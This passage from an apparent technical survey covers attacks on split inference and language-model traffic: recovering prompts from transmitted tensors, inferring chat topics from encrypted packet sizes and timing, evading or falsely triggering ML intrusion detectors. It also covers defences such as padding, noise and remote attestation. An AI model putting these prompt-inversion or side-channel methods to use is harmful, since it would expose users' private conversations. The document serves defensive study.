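Newer attacks make a late split less reassuring. *DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) replaced the simple preference for smooth pictures with a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned what pictures look like from a large collection, and reconstructed images from deep layers of a large vision model. But a generator can invent plausible details, so even a sharp reconstruction may be wrong in places.

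Attackers also need few examples. The attack in *What Your Features Reveal* (2025) only needs to query the device. It learns from fewer than 4,096 pairs of pictures and tensors, and the ten cameras in one plant take 4,096 pictures in 82 seconds. Once trained, the attack reconstructs each new picture in one step.

### Split language models

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. The device turns each token into a list of numbers, runs the first layers and sends one list per token to the cloud. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) divides Mistral 7B this way. Each list has 4,096 two-byte numbers, so a five-letter word that is a single token becomes about eight kilobytes. Splitting a language model therefore uses far more bandwidth than sending the text, and the main reasons to do it are privacy and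 control of the model.

It is doubtful that sending a language model's internal numbers to the cloud, instead of the text, keeps the text private. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that language models turn different texts into different internal numbers. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two texts that gave the same numbers. In principle, someone who knows the weights can therefore recover the exact text from these numbers, and the paper presents an algorithm that does so.

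Fan and colleagues built a faster attack, in which the server knows the whole model and follows the protocol but tries to recover the user's prompt. The server searches for lists of numbers, one for each position in the prompt, that would produce the tensor it received. It adjusts all the lists at once, then picks the real token nearest to each.

The attack was tested on ten models from the Qwen3 and Falcon3 families, with the first five blocks of layers on the user's device. The prompts came from 805 general questions and 7,321 conversations between patients and doctors. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B, 99.9 per cent of the tokens in the reconstructed medical prompts were correct. For Falcon3-1B, the most resistant model, the figure was 96.8 per cent. Against a mid-sized model, the attack took about seven minutes per general question on one consumer graphics card. That is slow for mass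 surveillance but fast enough to target a particular patient.

Cunningham's attacker knows less, because the device runs the first two and last two of Mistral's 32 layers and the server doesn't have the weights for those layers. Cunningham trained a small network on about 880 pairs of tokens and tensors, and it identified 59 per cent of new tokens. With eight layers on the device before the split, it identified 35 per cent. The test had only 221 tokens, and results varied by about ten percentage points between runs, so these figures are rough.

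They also contradict the claim in the paper's introduction that reconstruction is "computationally intractable" without the table that turns tokens into numbers. The attacker didn't have this table and still recovered more than half of the tokens. Cunningham describes the result as a lower bound, because the attack examined each token separately and ignored which words tend to follow each other.

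How much the server's operator knows about the device's layers therefore matters a great deal. A company that made the model and also runs the server knows every layer. If the model is public, anyone can download the layers, so Cunningham's protection requires the user to retrain the local ones privately.

In some systems, several participants each run a few of a model's layers on their own computers. Any participant might then attack the one before it, as *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) demonstrates. In a comparison by Fan and colleagues, that attack recovered about 98 per cent of the tokens. All of these are laboratory results, and none of the studies reports such an attack on a system in use.

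### Changing the tensor on the way

Someone who controls the path between device and server could also alter the tensor. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) describes attacks that add a small disturbance *ξ* to the tensor, with no entry larger than *ε*. To make the server's answer wrong, the attacker can look for the disturbance that increases its error most:

maximise over *ξ*: *L*(*f*<sub>2</sub>(*v* + *ξ*), *y*), with every |*ξ*<sub>*i*</sub>| ≤ *ε*

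where *y* is the correct answer. This is the same idea as an adversarial example, but the attacker changes the numbers halfway through the network, so the picture itself stays intact. An inspector who looks at the stored picture would find nothing wrong with it.

*Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) studies a more elaborate attack on three image networks, including VGG19 and MobileNet. The attacker records tensors on their way to the server and trains an autoencoder on them to learn what genuine ones look like. The attacker then compresses a new tensor, shifts the compressed version slightly and decompresses the result. The attacker wants this altered tensor to produce a wrong answer with high confidence, because a server that flags only uncertain answers would accept it.

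An intruder in one of the four plants might only need to record the tensor of a sound part and send it again whenever a cracked part passes.

Encryption stops all these changes if both ends check each other's certificates. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard encryption for web traffic, also detects altered and repeated messages.

*Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization* (2025) considers both an untrustworthy server and someone who reads the traffic. Encryption protects only against the person reading the traffic, because the server has to decrypt the tensor to run the remaining layers. A dishonest server also doesn't need to alter the tensor, since it can return a false result. Trusted execution on the cloud side could prevent the machine's operator from accessing the data, if the hardware works as intended.

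### What packet sizes reveal

As with the plants' model updates, encryption leaves the size and timing of messages visible. With most modern TLS connections,

encrypted size = original size + a constant

If the cloud server sends the word "sound" or "defective" for each part, the messages differ by four bytes, so someone watching the line can count the faulty parts without decrypting anything. If the connection doesn't resend lost messages, an intruder could also drop only the longer ones. The company can prevent both attacks at no cost by using codes of the same length for both results.

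Language models are harder to protect because most stream their answers, sending each token as soon as it is ready. Packet sizes then reveal token lengths. Weiss and colleagues (2024) described this leak in AI assistants. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), they used the sequence of lengths to reconstruct 27 per cent of responses and infer the topic of 53 per cent.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could detect a single topic in encrypted conversations with a language model. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to 28 language models. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions, recorded the encrypted answers, and trained classifiers on the packet sizes and the time between packets. They kept 20 versions out of training to test whether the classifiers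 would recognize new wording.

The main score combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of target conversations caught. A perfect classifier scores 100 per cent and a random one about 50. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97 per cent. The lowest score was 71 per cent, for one of Amazon's models. Packet sizes alone were usually enough to identify the target conversations.

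### False alarms among 10,000 conversations

Real eavesdroppers would find few conversations about money laundering, so McDonald and Bar Or estimated their classifier's precision for one target conversation among 10,000 others. They report 100 per cent precision for 17 models when the classifier caught 5 to 20 per cent of the target conversations, and for eight of those models when it caught half.

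These figures rest on a small test. They fit a test set of about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total. A single false alarm among 2,340 questions would mean about 4.27 per 10,000. A classifier that catches half of the target conversations would then have a precision of

0.5 / (0.5 + 4.27) = 10.5 per cent

McDonald and Bar Or give exactly this figure for four of the models. A single false alarm may therefore account for the difference between 100 and 10.5 per cent, and the test is too small to show that an eavesdropper monitoring millions of people would raise almost no false alarms. Microsoft's shorter public account, *Whisper Leak* (2025), also calls the precision figures projections that depend on the limited test data.

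For other models the attack would already be impractical. With GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud, for example, the estimated precision was 1.1 per cent when the classifier caught 5 per cent of the target conversations, or about 90 false alarms for each correct detection. More training data improved the attack on this model, though, and an eavesdropper could also improve it by combining several conversations by the same person.

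McDonald and Bar Or began telling providers of the attack in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI added protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to make changes or never replied. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reports no sign that anyone had used the attack outside research.

### From topics to whole conversations

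In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the text itself. Their attacker uses the same application as the victim, asks thousands of similar questions and records the traffic. When the victim's traffic arrives, the attacker finds the recorded conversations with the most similar traffic patterns. A language model then writes an answer that fits the observed lengths and guesses the question behind it. The attacker sends the guessed question to the application, compares the new traffic with the victim's, and repeats the process to improve the guess.

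In tests with medical and legal questions, Zhang and colleagues report recovering about 70 per cent of the information in each conversation. They measured similarity of meaning as well as of characters and phrases, so the figure is not the share of words recovered. The attacker knew the application and its subject, and many of the medical questions asked which disease from a given list matched some symptoms, so free conversation would probably be harder to recover.

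Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted conversations with ten open models for *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. A classifier identified the model 97.7 per cent of the time. It was also used to identify the type of request, such as programming or summarizing, from the answer's traffic alone. It was right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for random guessing among the six types. But the conversations used only 60 different prompts, and the classifier was always given the possible types in advance.

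They also studied groups of AI agents, programs that call a language model repeatedly to complete a task. A classifier using all the traffic correctly identified which of ten types of task was running about 86 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed all information about sizes, it was still right 54 to 59 per cent of the time, because tasks differ in how often and when the agents call the model. The researchers ran the model on their own server, so delays on a real network might make the timing less useful.

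Some methods for speeding up a model add another leak. In speculative decoding, the system guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them. Correct guesses reach the user together, so an observer can tell from the traffic which parts of the answer were easy to predict. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes a study that used this to identify which of 50 prompts a user had sent, a task where random guessing would be right 2 per cent of the time. When the model's answers varied little, accuracy was 78 to 100 per cent across four versions of speculative decoding. When they varied more, it fell to 24 per cent for one version but remained above 99 per cent for another.

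### The cost of hiding the input from the server

A device can add random noise to a tensor before sending it. Fan and colleagues tried this with a small Qwen3 model and the general questions. The reconstructed tokens were 99 per cent correct at a noise variance of 0.01 and 95 per cent correct at 0.1. A variance of 1 reduced this to 4 per cent but also made the model's own answers useless. Falcon3-1B had no useful setting either, because the attacker still got 79 per cent of the tokens right at a variance of 1.

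Carefully chosen noise works better. PriPert, a defence designed by Fan and colleagues, searches for changes that mislead the attacker as much as possible while affecting the answer as little as possible. In their printed example, the reconstructed question was mostly nonsense. The model still gave a sensible answer at the two highest settings but misinterpreted the question at a lower one. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) reports a method that reduces the attack's success by more than 30 per cent and adds less than 9 per cent to the delay. Against an attack that recovers 99 per cent of the tokens, a 30 per cent reduction would still leave about 69 per cent recoverable.

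Splitting a language model at a later layer adds little delay. Cunningham measured about three milliseconds for each extra layer on the device's graphics card, compared with a total of 120 milliseconds per token, most of it spent waiting for the network. But the later split gives limited protection if the server knows those layers. When Fan and colleagues moved the split from two blocks to seven and set half of the transmitted values to zero, the share of tokens recovered correctly fell from 99.8 to 78 per cent, which is often still enough to understand a medical question.

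A device that can run many layers of a model may also be able to run the whole model. The graphics card in Cunningham's experiment produced about 39 tokens a second when it ran all of Mistral 7B, but only 8 to 17 when it split the model with the cloud. For a model of this size, running it entirely on the device would be faster and more private. Splitting makes sense only for models that don't fit on the device.

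Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on an encrypted picture or text without decrypting it. Cunningham estimates that this takes 100 to 1,000 times the normal running time. The plants' 30-millisecond detector would take between 3 and 30 seconds, and the faulty part would be long gone. A hospital that sends a few scans an hour might accept the wait. In secure multi-party computation, several computers each hold a share of the data that is meaningless on its own. Cunningham estimates that this is 8 to 50 times slower than normal, so the detector would take at least 240 milliseconds.

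### The cost of hiding sizes and timing

Protecting the traffic of a language model is much cheaper. McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was both easy to attack and hard to protect:

| Defence | Attack score without it | Attack score with it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add text of random length to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly larger messages |
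| Send tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in small jumps |
| Insert dummy packets at random times | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral chose random padding, which hides the length of individual tokens better than the length of whole answers. Suppose an answer has 300 tokens, or about 1,350 characters, and the provider adds between 0 and 31 random characters to each token. The padding adds 4,650 characters on average, but that total typically varies by only about 160. An eavesdropper who knows the rule can subtract the average and estimate the answer's length fairly well. The padding also doesn't change the number of packets or the gaps between them. McDonald and Bar Or nevertheless think that the padding on Microsoft's service makes the attack too weak to be a practical risk, at least with current methods.

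Sending tokens in groups worked better for most other models tested. At 50 tokens a second, groups of five would give the user ten updates a second, so the grouping would be hardly noticeable. Larger groups hide more but make the text appear less smoothly. Grouping doesn't always help, though. Alibaba's models already sent about four tokens at a time, and the attack still scored 99 per cent.

A provider's defence may also leave the user's connection exposed. Many chat applications run on a company's own server, which gets answers from a provider such as OpenAI and forwards them to the user. Zhang and colleagues found that common software for such applications forwards the answer one token at a time, even if the provider sent it in groups or with padding. In a test with padding only between the provider and the application, they identified the correct topic from ten options about 90 per cent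 of the time by watching the user's connection.

The company with the four plants could check whether its assistant for shift reports forwards text this way. Turning streaming off would be simpler, since a shift report doesn't need to appear word by word. At 50 tokens a second, a 300-token report would arrive after six seconds, and an eavesdropper would learn only its total length and how long it took to write.

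## Learned intrusion detection as a defence and as a target

An intrusion detection system monitors a network for signs of attack. Older systems compare traffic with a list of known attack patterns, while learned ones calculate a score from measurements of the traffic, such as packet sizes and timing. These measurements can help a defender recognize an attack without decrypting the traffic, just as they help an eavesdropper identify an encrypted conversation. In a software-defined network, a high score can directly trigger a forwarding rule that blocks the traffic.

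### From a flow to a blocking rule

An SDN controller can collect counters from every switch, so it may detect a slow scan that touches only one machine in each plant. It can also block the source at the nearest switch. *MLDAS* (Benlloch, Romero and colleagues, 2026) adds that many useful measurements, such as a flow's duration and its packet and byte counts, take little extra work to collect because OpenFlow switches already provide them. A flood produces many packets in quick succession, a scan produces many short flows, and password guessing produces repeated connections to the same service.

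The controller's view also has gaps. Detection systems often inspect only a flow's first packet, so an attacker can evade them by starting with harmless packets and attacking later, unless the detector keeps reading the flow's counters. Wildcard rules combine many flows into one counter.

TeraFlowSDN is an open-source controller from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). As *A Machine-Learning-Based Cyberattack Detector for a Cloud-Based SDN Controller* (2023) describes it, programs at the edge of the network summarize the traffic, so the controller doesn't have to receive all of it. Suppose an intruder has installed cryptocurrency-mining software on a camera in one of the four plants, and the software has an encrypted connection to a mining service:

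1. A router copies the traffic to a nearby program, which groups packets with the same addresses and ports and calculates statistics for each flow. The mining flow might have two packets a second, with an average of 80 bytes each.
2. The program sends the statistics that the classifier needs to the controller. The published neural network uses ten of them. It standardizes each value *x* to *z* = (*x* − *μ*)/*σ*, where *μ* is the average in the training data and *σ* measures how much the values vary. If *μ* is 680 bytes and *σ* is 400, the camera's 80 bytes become −1.5.
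3. The classifier turns these numbers into a probability of mining, say 97 per cent.
4. If the probability reaches the operator's threshold, another program prepares a blocking rule.
5. The controller writes the rule to the router, which drops the connection's later packets.

### Reported accuracy

The TeraFlowSDN developers trained the neural network on emulated 5G traffic from a laboratory at the telecom company Telefónica and report an accuracy of 99.996 per cent. The balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of mining and normal records classified correctly, was 99.543 per cent. If mining was the rarer class, these figures imply that the network missed about 0.9 per cent of it and that at most 0.4 per cent of the test records were mining. A program that labelled every record normal would then have been about 99.6 per cent accurate. The controller used a different model, a random forest,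 which combines many decision trees.

*SDNGuardStack* (Ashikuzzaman, Abhi and colleagues, 2026) combines two tree-based models and a neural network, with a fourth model to make the final decision. It achieved a reported 99.98 per cent accuracy on InSDN, a dataset of 343,889 flow records from a software-defined network. A single decision tree scored 99.97 per cent, so combining the models barely improved accuracy. The paper's tables list 117,150 port-scan records after the split into training and test data but only 98,129 before it, so the exact figures are doubtful.

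The flow's ID number influenced the combined model most, and its source port and address also mattered. The TeraFlowSDN developers left out addresses and ports because attackers can easily change them. A model that learns which addresses the attackers used in one laboratory will do well on data from that laboratory but may fail elsewhere.

*Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Amaral, Moro and Malheiro, 2026) uses a simpler classifier that compares each new record with the five most similar training records. It was trained on data from a university campus network and had a reported accuracy of 96.7 per cent. But the test had only 30 records, and the classifier's one mistake was a false alarm on one of the 15 normal records. With so few records, the actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 32 per cent.

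### One true alarm in a hundred

Suppose one flow in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 99 per cent of hostile flows but also flags 1 per cent of legitimate ones. For a million flows:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are correct, or about 1 per cent. A person who spends one minute on each alarm would need 168 hours to check them all. In general, the share of correct alarms is

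*dπ* / (*dπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

where *π* is the share of hostile flows, *d* the share of these that the detector catches, and *f* the share of legitimate flows it flags. For half the alarms to be correct, *f* would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

Test data usually contain far more attacks than this. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) set four detectors to flag 1 per cent of legitimate flows. About 97 per cent of their alarms were correct, because attacks made up 27 per cent of the test flows. About 80 per cent of the records in InSDN are attacks. Neither accuracy nor the share of correct alarms carries over to a network with fewer attacks, so an operator needs to know *d* and *f* separately.

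An operator can reduce false alarms by acting only when the detector flags at least three of a computer's last 20 flows. If mistakes are independent, the chance of a false alarm for those 20 flows is then about 0.1 per cent. A scan or flood would still trigger the alarm because it produces many hostile flows. But mistakes are often not independent. A new backup program might look unusual every time it connects, and the detector would then flag it repeatedly.

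### Whether test traffic resembles real traffic

Researchers often divide a dataset at random into training and test records. Flows from the same attack, which are often nearly identical, can then end up in both parts. With such a split, Zaro's four detectors caught 99.9 to 100 per cent of attacks. When Zaro trained three of them on earlier traffic and tested them on later traffic, they caught 96.2 to 99.8 per cent, and false alarms rose from about 1 per cent to between 1.4 and 1.6 per cent.

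A harder test removes a whole family of attacks, such as port scans, from the training data and then checks whether the detector catches it. Zaro did this for six families in a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used dataset:

| Detector | Known attacks caught | Unseen families caught, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost (trees trained one after another) | 100.0% | 40.2% |
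| Convolutional neural network | 99.9% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 22.8% |

Detectors trained only on normal traffic did not close the gap. A second dataset gave similar results. Zaro had planned to use slightly altered versions of known attacks as a substitute for new ones, but the detectors caught at least 90.9 per cent of them. A detector that catches slightly altered versions of known attacks may therefore still miss most attacks of a new kind.

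All these figures come from public datasets. Liu, Tayeen and colleagues (2026) note in *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* that real traffic is often too sensitive to publish, and that existing datasets may be outdated or come from restricted environments. A detector for the four plants would have to learn their normal traffic, in which a few cameras send enormous amounts of data day and night.

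### Changing numbers and changing packets

A flow's feature vector is the list of measurements that a detector receives for that flow. A researcher can change these numbers directly in an experiment, but a real attacker has to send packets that produce the new numbers and still carry out the attack.

Suppose a flow has 10 packets and 5,000 bytes, an average of 500 bytes per packet. If a researcher changes the average to 400 and leaves the other numbers alone, the result describes a flow that can't exist. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) acknowledges that its own tests did not enforce such relationships. Some features also depend on the victim. An attacker can decide when to send a packet, but not how long the server takes to answer.

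*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) cites four conditions that Pierazzi and colleagues set for a realistic attack. The attacker must be able to make the change, the attack must still work, the change must remain after packets are converted into features, and the result must look plausible. Changing one feature can also change others. For example, adding bytes to a packet increases both the packet's size and the flow's total size. Success rates measured on feature vectors therefore tend to overstate what an attacker could achieve.

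Few published attacks meet the harder condition. Dongqi Han and colleagues changed the traffic itself by altering the time between packets and adding packets. Their attacker knew how the detector calculated its features but did not know the model. *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 97 per cent of this traffic evaded detection, and that a defence reduced the figure to 50 per cent. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* also mentions ETA, an attack that stays within the limits of real traffic and never queries the target detector. Both are laboratory attacks that need data representative of the victim's network.

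In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026) found that an attack called PANDA lost most of its effect when they saved the altered traffic as a packet recording and read it back. PANDA had seemed to meet the condition too, because it changes only the time between packets and can turn its result back into a packet sequence. But the recording stores times in whole microseconds, and each packet has to come after the one before it, which partly undid the carefully chosen changes.

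Bunzel and Siwakoti also built two detectors for PANDA, both with almost no false alarms. The first caught 99.7 per cent of the altered traffic, working on the altered numbers before they became packets. The second caught 98.6 per cent, working on the saved recordings, most of which the original detector would have recognized as malicious anyway. Neither result shows how well the detectors would work against altered packets that still evade the original detector, and the simulated attacker didn't know about either of the new ones.

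### Attacks that transfer between detectors

An attacker who can't examine a company's detector can train a substitute, prepare an attack against it and hope that the attack also works on the real one. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) tested this with eight methods of altering attack flows, using a neural network as the substitute. Alatawi tried the altered flows on 15 detectors, including the substitute. The data came from a collection of 6.3 million flow records.

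On average, the detectors caught 87 per cent of attacks in the unaltered data and 67 per cent after Alatawi added the altered flows. The paper gives the average share of altered flows that evaded detection as both 41 and 56 per cent. The 56 per cent figure fits the detection rates better. With 230,879 unaltered attack flows and 205,224 altered ones in the test, the detectors must have missed about 55 per cent of the altered ones for the overall rate to fall to 67 per cent.

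By the same calculation, about 71 per cent of the altered flows evaded Alatawi's random forest, while Zaro's random forest caught 99.7 per cent of altered attacks. The two studies used different datasets and attack methods, but the limits they placed on the attacker probably also affected the results. Zaro changed only 42 features that an attacker could plausibly control, whereas Alatawi altered feature vectors without requiring that real packets could produce them.

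### Adversarial training, ensembles and multi-stage detection

Alatawi compared adversarial training with ensembles, which combine several models, for example by a vote, and with a combination of the two:

| Defence | Balanced accuracy with altered flows included | Altered flows that evade detection |
|---|---|---|
| None (average of 15 detectors) | 79% | 56% |
| Ensembles | 87% | 52–60% |
| Adversarial training (average) | 82% | 25% |
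| Adversarially trained ensemble | 98% | 3% |

Voting hardly reduced evasion, because models trained on the same data often have the same weaknesses. The combination did very well, but Alatawi trained it on examples of all eight attack methods used in the test, so its 3 per cent figure is little evidence of how it would perform against a ninth. Even with this training, 27 per cent of the flows altered by one method evaded it.

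The TeraFlowSDN developers also used adversarial training. They generated altered mining flows with a neural network that learned to imitate the statistics of real ones, and retrained their classifier on these flows. The share of altered flows that evaded the classifier fell from 48 to 1 per cent. They tested it on flows generated by other neural networks of the same kind, and again changed feature vectors instead of packets.

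Soltani and colleagues added a second stage to an adversarially trained ensemble. If the ensemble classifies a flow as harmless, an autoencoder trained only on normal traffic checks it again. The system's F1 score on the NSL-KDD dataset was 84 per cent for unaltered data, and 77 and 89 per cent for two kinds of altered data. On a second dataset, UNSW-NB15, a much simpler method that compares each flow with similar ones had a higher F1 score in every test. The TeraFlowSDN developers consider NSL-KDD a poor reflection of modern traffic.

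Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, instead used disagreement between six models as a warning sign. Their system combines this with how uncertain the models are and how far a flow lies from normal traffic. It then guesses the type of manipulation and gives more weight to the models that handle that type best. They tested it with seven kinds of attack on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, another public dataset:

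| Defence | Accuracy without an attack | Average accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 98.3% | 80.9% |
| Adversarially trained ensemble | 99.3% | 80.3% |
| Multi-stage system | 96.3% | 84.8% |

Adversarial training helped in Alatawi's tests but not in Olukola and Rahimi's, which used only one method of altering flows for the training. Most of the multi-stage system's gain was against an attack that adds random noise to the features, where accuracy rose from 54.5 to 83.8 per cent. On a second dataset, the system did no better than an ordinary ensemble (52.7 against 52.9 per cent).

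The extra 2 percentage points of errors on unaltered traffic could also add about 20,000 false alarms per million legitimate flows, if all of those errors were false alarms. The warning for manipulated flows has a separate threshold, which Olukola and Rahimi set to allow 10 per cent false alarms, but in a later test the warning flagged only 2.4 per cent of the flows altered with the fast gradient sign method.

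They also tested two attacks by someone who knows the whole system, and the better one succeeded 4.2 per cent of the time. But neither attack lowered the system's suspicion score at all, although both were partly designed to. The attacks may have been weak, like the simple attacks on defensive distillation.

### Making a detector block the wrong traffic

An attacker who can't evade a detector may still be able to trigger it. Liu and colleagues mention attacks that make harmless traffic look malicious. If flagged traffic is blocked automatically, these attacks could stop production, just as false reports could if they reached an agent that disconnects computers. The following examples are inferred from how the systems work, and none of the detection studies discussed here tested them.

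Benlloch and colleagues assume that attackers can forge the source addresses of their packets. If the controller blocks by source address, an intruder in one of the plants could send a flood that appears to come from the edge server. The controller would then block the edge server, and the sorting machinery would stop receiving results. The controller can avoid this by blocking the switch port where the flood enters, which the intruder can't forge as easily. In Amaral and colleagues' experiment, the switch in the attacker's part of the network applied the block.

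A rule that blocks a destination can do even more damage. In the TeraFlowSDN demonstration, the rule matched a protocol, a destination address and a port, and the developers note that the controller could install it at a customer's other sites too. This makes sense when the destination is a mining service. But if an intruder used one compromised camera to make a single connection to the company's cloud service look like mining, the same rule could cut off all four plants from that service.

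Raising the detector's alarm threshold makes alarms harder to provoke but lets more real attacks through. A stolen copy of the detector would help an attacker both provoke alarms and evade detection. An intruder who can alter the measurements in the controller's database wouldn't need to send any suspicious traffic.

False alarms can also affect what the system learns. Benlloch and colleagues' system re-evaluates its models after every 200 flows, or sooner if the current model's accuracy falls below 98 per cent. It discards those with too many errors and selects the fastest of the rest. Measuring errors requires labels showing which recent flows were attacks. If an operator took these labels from the detector's own alarms, provoked alarms would count as correct, and the system might select the model that is easiest to provoke into false alarms.

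### Automatic blocking or human confirmation

The main argument for automatic blocking is that an intruder can reach a second machine before a person can read an alarm, investigate it and write a rule. Amaral and colleagues cite figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that intruders took 29 minutes on average in 2025 to move from the first machine to a second, and 27 seconds in the fastest case.

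In Amaral and colleagues' test, the system blocked an attack after 21 seconds. They compare this with the 27-second record, but the comparison is weak because the test was a single flood in an emulated network, and floods are much easier to notice than an intruder logging in to a second machine. The switch also reported its flows only once every 60 seconds, so an attack that began just after a report could continue for nearly a minute before the detector received any data about it. The name of one model file suggests that at least part of the work dates from 2019.

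The argument for having a person confirm alarms is that attacks are rare, so most alarms are false. If only 1 per cent of alarms are correct, automatic blocking would interrupt 9,999 legitimate flows to stop 99 hostile ones. A person can check whether a suspicious program is a new backup tool, or call the plant before disconnecting its edge server. But people don't cope well with 10,000 alarms. Someone who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 99 per cent of the time, and might easily fall into that habit.

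The better choice depends on what the controller would block. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is correct, *H* the harm that blocking a real attack prevents, and *C* the cost of blocking something harmless. Blocking at once is worthwhile if

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*

or *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*). Suppose blocking a real attack saves €20,000 on average. If wrongly disconnecting an office computer costs €50, the controller should act on any alarm with more than a 0.25 per cent chance of being correct. If wrongly disconnecting an edge server stops a plant and costs €10,000, the chance has to be above 33 per cent. With 1 per cent of alarms correct, the company could block office computers automatically and have a person confirm any block on an edge server. Alarms about four edge servers should also be few enough for someone to check properly.

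This calculation assumes that future alarms resemble past ones. An intruder who provokes alarms on purpose lowers *p*, perhaps to almost zero, and will choose the machines with the highest *C*. The company could therefore also limit how many machines the controller may block in an hour without approval.

As of 2023, TeraFlowSDN could respond to alarms only by blocking traffic, but its developers proposed gentler responses for uncertain alarms. The controller could wait for more alerts, let a block expire after a set time, send the traffic over a longer route with spare capacity, or redirect it to a program that examines it more closely. But for the cameras, even a short detour could make the results arrive too late.

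## Attestation, isolation and other protections for the infrastructure

An intrusion detector responds after an attack has begun. The company with the four plants can also check a machine's software before giving it anything valuable, and limit what an intruder could reach from that machine.

### How remote attestation works

Suppose the company sends its defect detector to the plants only in encrypted form, and a key server at its head office holds the key. Before an edge server can get the key, it has to pass remote attestation, a cryptographic proof, rooted in hardware, of which software a distant machine has started:

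1. As the edge server starts, each program calculates a hash of the next one before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the program changes. A security chip combines each new hash with its existing record *r*, so that *r* becomes *H*(*r*, new hash), where *H* is the hash function. Later software can add to this record but can't rewrite it.
2. The key server sends a random number. The chip signs this number together with *r*, using a private key that never leaves the chip. An intruder can't reuse an old report, because the number is new each time.
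3. The key server checks the signature and compares *r* with the value for approved software.
4. If they match, the key server sends the decryption key in a form that only this edge server can read.

A separate attestation service often examines the report and issues a signed result. According to Microsoft, the program that holds the secrets should then check that the result is authentic, comes from a trusted authority, is still valid and conforms to the administrator's policy.

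Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) recommends combining attestation with provenance, which is evidence of where a component came from and how it was built, for AI that runs on the customer's hardware. The key server should require both kinds of evidence, because an approved server can load a poisoned model and a compromised server can run an authentic one.

Microsoft also recommends treating the release of a key as a renewable lease, which expires when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state. With a one-hour lease, a plant that loses its connection has to stop inspecting within the hour, but extending the lease to a week might let a compromised server keep working for up to a week.

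The guidance contains no measurements of overhead. *End-to-End Security for SDN Controllers in Distributed K8s Environments* (Khan and Nanda, 2026) reports that one attestation of a network controller took 25 milliseconds. That delay hardly matters if attestation happens once an hour. Managing the keys for many kinds of device probably takes more work. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (Sen and Dasgupta, 2026) notes that edge hardware ranges from powerful gateways to minimal sensors, which makes it hard to use attestation everywhere. The company might therefore be able to use attestation on its four edge servers but not on its 40 cameras.

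### What a correct report leaves out

Suppose an attacker puts a photograph of an undamaged part in front of a camera. The edge server runs approved software with the approved weights, so its attestation report is correct and the key server releases the key. The detector then passes every cracked part. Attestation covers the software on the server, but the photograph changes only the data the software receives. Attesting the camera as well wouldn't help, because the camera is accurately recording the photograph.

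A physical test would work better. An inspector could put a part with a known crack on the belt every hour and see whether the machinery removes it. This would test the camera, the detector and the timing together, although an attacker inside the plant could take the photograph away before each test.

A measurement taken at startup can also miss an attack on a program that is already running. If an intruder exploits a flaw to change the program in memory, the file on the disk and its hash may stay the same.

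Attestation can also fail to establish which machine is at the other end of a connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into attested TLS, which adds attestation to an encrypted connection. In a diversion attack, the client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affects real products, including the system Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp. For the four plants, it matters most if an intruder controls both the route and one of the company's machines.

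Some developers want to attach the conditions for release to the model itself. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, which is meant to do this. The manifest's public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips, so it can't show how well the standard works on real hardware.

### Trusted execution on processors and graphics cards

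Even with attestation, the server's administrator could read the weights after the server decrypts them. To prevent this, the company could use a trusted execution environment, which isolates code and data even from the machine's operator. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. They encrypt its memory with keys that the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines, doesn't have. Intel's older SGX protects individual programs.

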